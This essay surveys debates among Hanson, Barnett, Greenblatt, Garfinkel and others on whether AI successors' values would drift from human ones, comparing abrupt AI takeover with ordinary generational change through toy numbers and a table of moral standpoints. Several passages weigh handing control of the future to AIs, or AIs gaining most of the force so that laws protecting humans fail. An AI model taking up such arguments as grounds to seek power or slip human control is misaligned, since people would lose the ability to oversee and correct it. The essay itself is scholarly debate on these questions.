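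Biology also limits people only while they keep ordinary human biology. Genetic engineering could change what humans want, and Hanson expects brain emulations to be at least as flexible as humans, perhaps more so once people can modify them directly. When Barnett asked about these cases, Shah said genetically engineered humans and emulations both seemed broadly fine, because he still expected their values to resemble his. He was more worried about aliens. So even Shah's view did not depend on biology itself, and an emulation might keep the relevant similarities better than a heavily engineered human.

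For trained systems, the limits on how much values change would have to come from training on human data and from the jobs AIs do. Hanson accepts that such systems could in principle have any values, but expects them at first to take on social roles close to those of humans. Those limits could disappear once AIs learn mostly from each other and work mostly for each other, whereas human children still get hungry however much their parents' culture has changed.

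### Whether speed matters

Some people told Hanson that AI values might change faster than human ones. He answered that human culture should also change quickly, and that he didn't see why clock time mattered. He thinks the important measure is how fast values change relative to the events that the minds holding them experience. A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Grace's account of their conversation, agreed that value drift is a concern for both humans and free AIs, but thought that AI makes it urgent by speeding up all change.

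The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that people can accept each generation changing by 1 percent, even if this eventually leads to a very different future. He worries more about an abrupt takeover, partly because people have less chance to influence whatever replaces them. At 1 percent a generation, half the original values would be gone after about 69 generations. That is over 1,700 years if a generation lasts 25 years, but about 35 years if it lasts six months. Someone who cares only about which values people end up with has no reason to prefer gradual change if abrupt change would lead to the same ones.

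A fast-changing society and a slow one may not end up with the same values. A slow society can wait for evidence about the results of one change before it makes the next, and some of that evidence takes just as long to arrive however fast minds think. Speed also matters a great deal to people living through the change. A woman who would have died before her descendants' values became repellent to her might instead have to live under them.

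### Generations that overlap

Because human generations overlap, each has a chance to object to what the next is doing. If digital minds took over within a few years, humans might lose that chance.

But overlap could also make things worse. Hanson (2012), in a comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, argues that when change speeds up and lives don't get shorter, people see values change more within their lifetimes. That gives them more reason to dislike the younger and more powerful people they live alongside. If values changed fifty times as fast as now, thirty years of overlap would bring 1,500 years' worth of change at today's rate. An old man would live with people as different from him as he is from people of the sixth century. This would happen in Hanson's human future too, so overlap doesn't clearly favour humans.

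The balance of power during the overlap matters more than how long the overlap lasts. Parents can influence a teenager partly because the teenager needs food and a home. A digital mind that could earn more than any human on its first day would not depend on us in that way. Hanson hopes older minds might retire and live off their investments, but admits this is far from assured if the world changes as much in a decade as it now would in a thousand years. Carlsmith doubts that laws protecting humans would hold once AIs had most of the force. The same doubt would apply to human descendants who became powerful enough to ignore their elders, though many of those elders would be their parents.

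### Whether humans have ever controlled the future

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questions whether humanity has any control over its future to lose. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace foraging, that states would grow, or that slavery would become common. He thinks that as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift, no generation really chooses the future.

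He suggests that people might fear more specific outcomes. Individuals might lose influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and decide what to make permanent. All of these could happen even if every AI did what its user wanted, because countries might still fail to cooperate, as they failed after 1945 to agree on international control of nuclear weapons.

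Garfinkel's argument supports Hanson's claim that human change was never under control, but not Hanson's relaxed attitude to AI, because how much freedom we have to choose an outcome is a separate question from how good it is. Garfinkel thinks that human biology strongly favours certain values, and that the AI revolution could turn out much worse by our standards than farming did by foragers' standards.

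Garfinkel also thinks that technology and economic growth have changed societies more than drifting values have. He roughly guesses that without that technology and growth, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from the average society of 10,000 BC. A reader pointed out that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in southern China for centuries, although the two have similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can last and matter a great deal, but he expects technology to matter more over very long periods.

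If Garfinkel is right, how much human values would have changed anyway depends on which human future we have in mind. Humans with fast-growing technology but no digital minds might change nearly as much as Hanson predicts, while humans whose technology stood still might change far less. Aaronson found the first future hard to imagine, because technology seems to lead towards ever more capable computers. A regime strong enough to prevent that would also greatly affect people's values.

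One reader of Barnett's post argued that even a total utilitarian should want humans to stay in charge for now, because humans could still hand over power later, whereas AIs that had taken power might never give it back. Barnett replied that keeping this choice open helps only if humans would choose well, and that waiting does harm because people die of old age in the meantime.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on Barnett's first point. Suppose a future run by humans is worth 10, and one run by AIs is equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing. Handing over now is worth 15 on average. If humans wait until they know which kind of AIs they have, and hand over only to the good kind, the average rises to 20. But if they would hand over to good AIs only one time in five, because of prejudice or because those in charge enjoy their power, waiting is worth 12. In this example,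 waiting is better only if humans would hand over to good AIs more than half the time.

Human changes can be irreversible too. Once farming had multiplied the population, most people could not have gone back to foraging. Hanson's great fear is that humanity will agree worldwide to prevent strange futures and will then slowly decay in the solar system. He would prefer humanity to spread through the galaxies, and he accepts that our descendants would then be very weird by our standards. He thinks that sending colonists to another star would end any chance of deciding together which changes to allow, so the future he prefers would also be irreversible.

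### An estimate of the difference

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in an exchange with Barnett that human control of the future would be about four times as good as control by AIs. He was judging by the values he would hold after much reflection, which he expects to be roughly utilitarian.

Greenblatt expects morally thoughtful humans to reach views much like his if they reflect for long enough, and expects AIs to agree with him less. He thinks current training methods may give AIs complicated and rather distorted values. Even if two minds both tried to create good experiences with the same computing power, he thinks one could easily achieve less than a hundredth as much as the other, by the other's standards.

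Barnett was unconvinced. He pointed out that humans did not evolve to be utilitarians either, and he found GPT-4 more interested in making others happy than most people are. He also argued that uncertainty about AIs' values is no reason to expect bad ones, just as not having seen the result of a die roll is no reason to expect a low number. Greenblatt said his own reasons were not very strong and that AIs trained specifically to be good successors might do much better.

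Greenblatt also guessed that the future would be about three times as good under his personal control as under human control in general. So if AI control is worth 1 by his standards, human control is worth 4 and his own control 12. On these figures, he would lose 8 if other humans took control instead of him, which is most of the 11 he would lose if AIs did. That supports Barnett's point that humans are not especially reliable at preserving any one person's values. But the drop from 4 to 1 is still a large loss, even when AIs are compared with human descendants rather than with him.

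### How the verdict depends on what matters

Barnett considers three moral standpoints. A total utilitarian loses nothing if successors want strange things, as long as they can be happy or get what they want. Barnett thinks AIs might even serve utilitarian aims better than humans would. Most humans are not utilitarians, and many want to leave wild land alone, even though data centres built there could support huge numbers of happy digital minds. He therefore thinks aligning AIs with human preferences may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian.

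He also expects humans to spend most of their resources on comfort for themselves and their families. Greenblatt objects that a minority with other aims could matter much more than its size suggests. Suppose 90 percent of resources belong to people who compete for status and 10 percent to people who want to create good lives. The first group might spend its money on beautiful land on Earth rather than computing power, so the second could buy most of the computing power cheaply and use it to run happy minds. If so, a total utilitarian stands to lose a lot if power passes from humans to AIs with no such minority among them.

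On the second standpoint, the survival of the human species matters in itself. This view offers a simple answer to Hanson, because human descendants with alien values would still be human and digital successors would not. On this view, the main danger of changing values is that successors might stop protecting humans. Barnett finds the standpoint unappealing, and notes that it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by a century to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 80 million on average, while the delay would let billions die. He also calls the view speciesist, since it treats a civilisation of AIs as worse merely because its members are not human.

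The third standpoint, which Barnett finds compelling along with the utilitarian one, is concerned with people alive now. They have strong reasons to want AIs that share human preferences, since those AIs would try to keep them alive. But they may also want AI soon, because it could make them rich and cure their diseases. Barnett cites the economist Charles Jones, who found that large gains in wealth could justify even a one in three chance of extinction if every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 6 units and each doubling of income adds 1. Three doublings raise the value to 9, which is just enough to offset a one in three risk of death. But if wealth could add at most 1 unit in total, people should not accept a risk above one in seven.

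Jones found more cautious answers in models where the benefits of wealth run out, unless AI also extended people's lives. Barnett thinks this makes a long pause in AI development likely to harm present people if the risk of extinction is below about one in three. A shorter pause could still help some of them. Suppose AI would let survivors live another 200 years but has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year delay would halve that risk. A young woman sure to survive the delay can expect 190 more years if the world waits and 160 if it doesn't. A man with an even chance of surviving the delay can expect about 98 if the world waits, so he would prefer to take the risk now. Barnett accepts that a brief pause would be worthwhile if it made AI much safer, but doubts that it would.

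### Consciousness and the worth of unfamiliar minds

Grace worried about a future in which a number in a ledger gets bigger and nobody experiences anything. Most total utilitarians would consider such a future worthless, however well its inhabitants behave. Hanson suggested that developers could cheaply add experience to every AI if customers wanted it. He guessed people would pay at least 5 percent more for a cook or chauffeur that really had experiences, but Grace thought they might prefer one that didn't. Hanson also said nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness, so customers could pay extra without knowing whether they had got it.

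Barnett thinks that consciousness is probably common among complex minds. Octopuses seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. Many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could do too. But octopuses and humans both have living brains that evolved to guide a body, so the octopus is weak evidence about software. If a society consisted mostly of copies of one design, and that design was wrongly believed to be conscious, nearly all the society's apparent happiness could be worthless. Human descendants would not carry that risk, and emulations would carry less of it than trained systems if copying a brain also copies whatever makes it conscious.

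Even if digital minds are conscious, we have to decide whether minds very different from ours can matter as much as we do. Barnett sees little reason to think that AIs with human moral concepts would deserve life and liberty less than we do. He compares a person who wants a luxury watch with an AI that wants to make a paperclip. Neither desire seems noble, but satisfying either could make a conscious being happy.

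Hanson thinks that preferring humans to AIs is like preferring people on Earth to those who move into space. Both could carry on our civilisation, and he expects people who are loyal to whatever descends from them to outcompete people who are loyal to their present form. That shows at most that his attitude is adaptive, which doesn't make it right. Mowshowitz defended favouring humans partly because he expects being human to go with other things he values.

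Barnett tested this preference for humans on Twitter by asking whether people would accept immigrants through a portal from another universe. In different versions, the immigrants were humans very like us, or they looked and acted human but cared only about their own families, or only about making paperclips. He argues that only favouritism towards humanity could explain much of the resistance to AIs. Greenblatt disagrees, because he thinks the same critics would be considerably more willing to accept aliens than AIs. He thinks they are mainly pessimistic about how AIs would behave, and probably too pessimistic in some cases. If he is right, better evidence about AIs could change these critics' minds, but not if they simply prefer humans.

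### Worthy successors and a recognisably human future

Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", meaning a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future beyond humanity. On this view, having human-like values or being able to outcompete us is not enough. People who disagree about morality will also disagree about what makes a successor worthy. Human descendants could fail the standard too, since being our grandchildren would not make them worthy.

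Moorhouse contrasts Faggella's view with the view that a good future must remain recognisably human. People who hold this second view might find a future run by AIs empty of what they care about, even if the AIs had reflected carefully on morality and did nothing that offended anyone. They would also have to worry about human descendants who engineered away friendship or grief. The comparison is awkward for them, but they can consistently oppose such changes in both humans and machines.

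| Standpoint | What drift costs | What moral progress gains |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Wellbeing, if successors stop creating happy lives | Possibly an enormous number of happy lives |
| Preserving the human species | Possibly everything, if successors stop protecting humans | More secure protection for humans |
| Benefiting people alive now | Harm within their lifetimes, which could become very long | Better treatment, if it comes soon enough |
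| A recognisably human future | Familiar ways of living and caring | Improvements that leave those things in place |
| A worthy successor | The qualities that made the successor worthy | Possibly most of the future's value |

Few people hold only one of these views. Someone could want her children to live in a familiar world and also hope that stranger and better minds will exist elsewhere. Moorhouse thinks that people who want the future to stay human and people who want worthy successors might be able to trade or compromise. If they divided up space, those who want a human future would have to accept that minds unlike us would shape most of the universe, and those who want successors would have to leave some of it to humans who might never use it as well.
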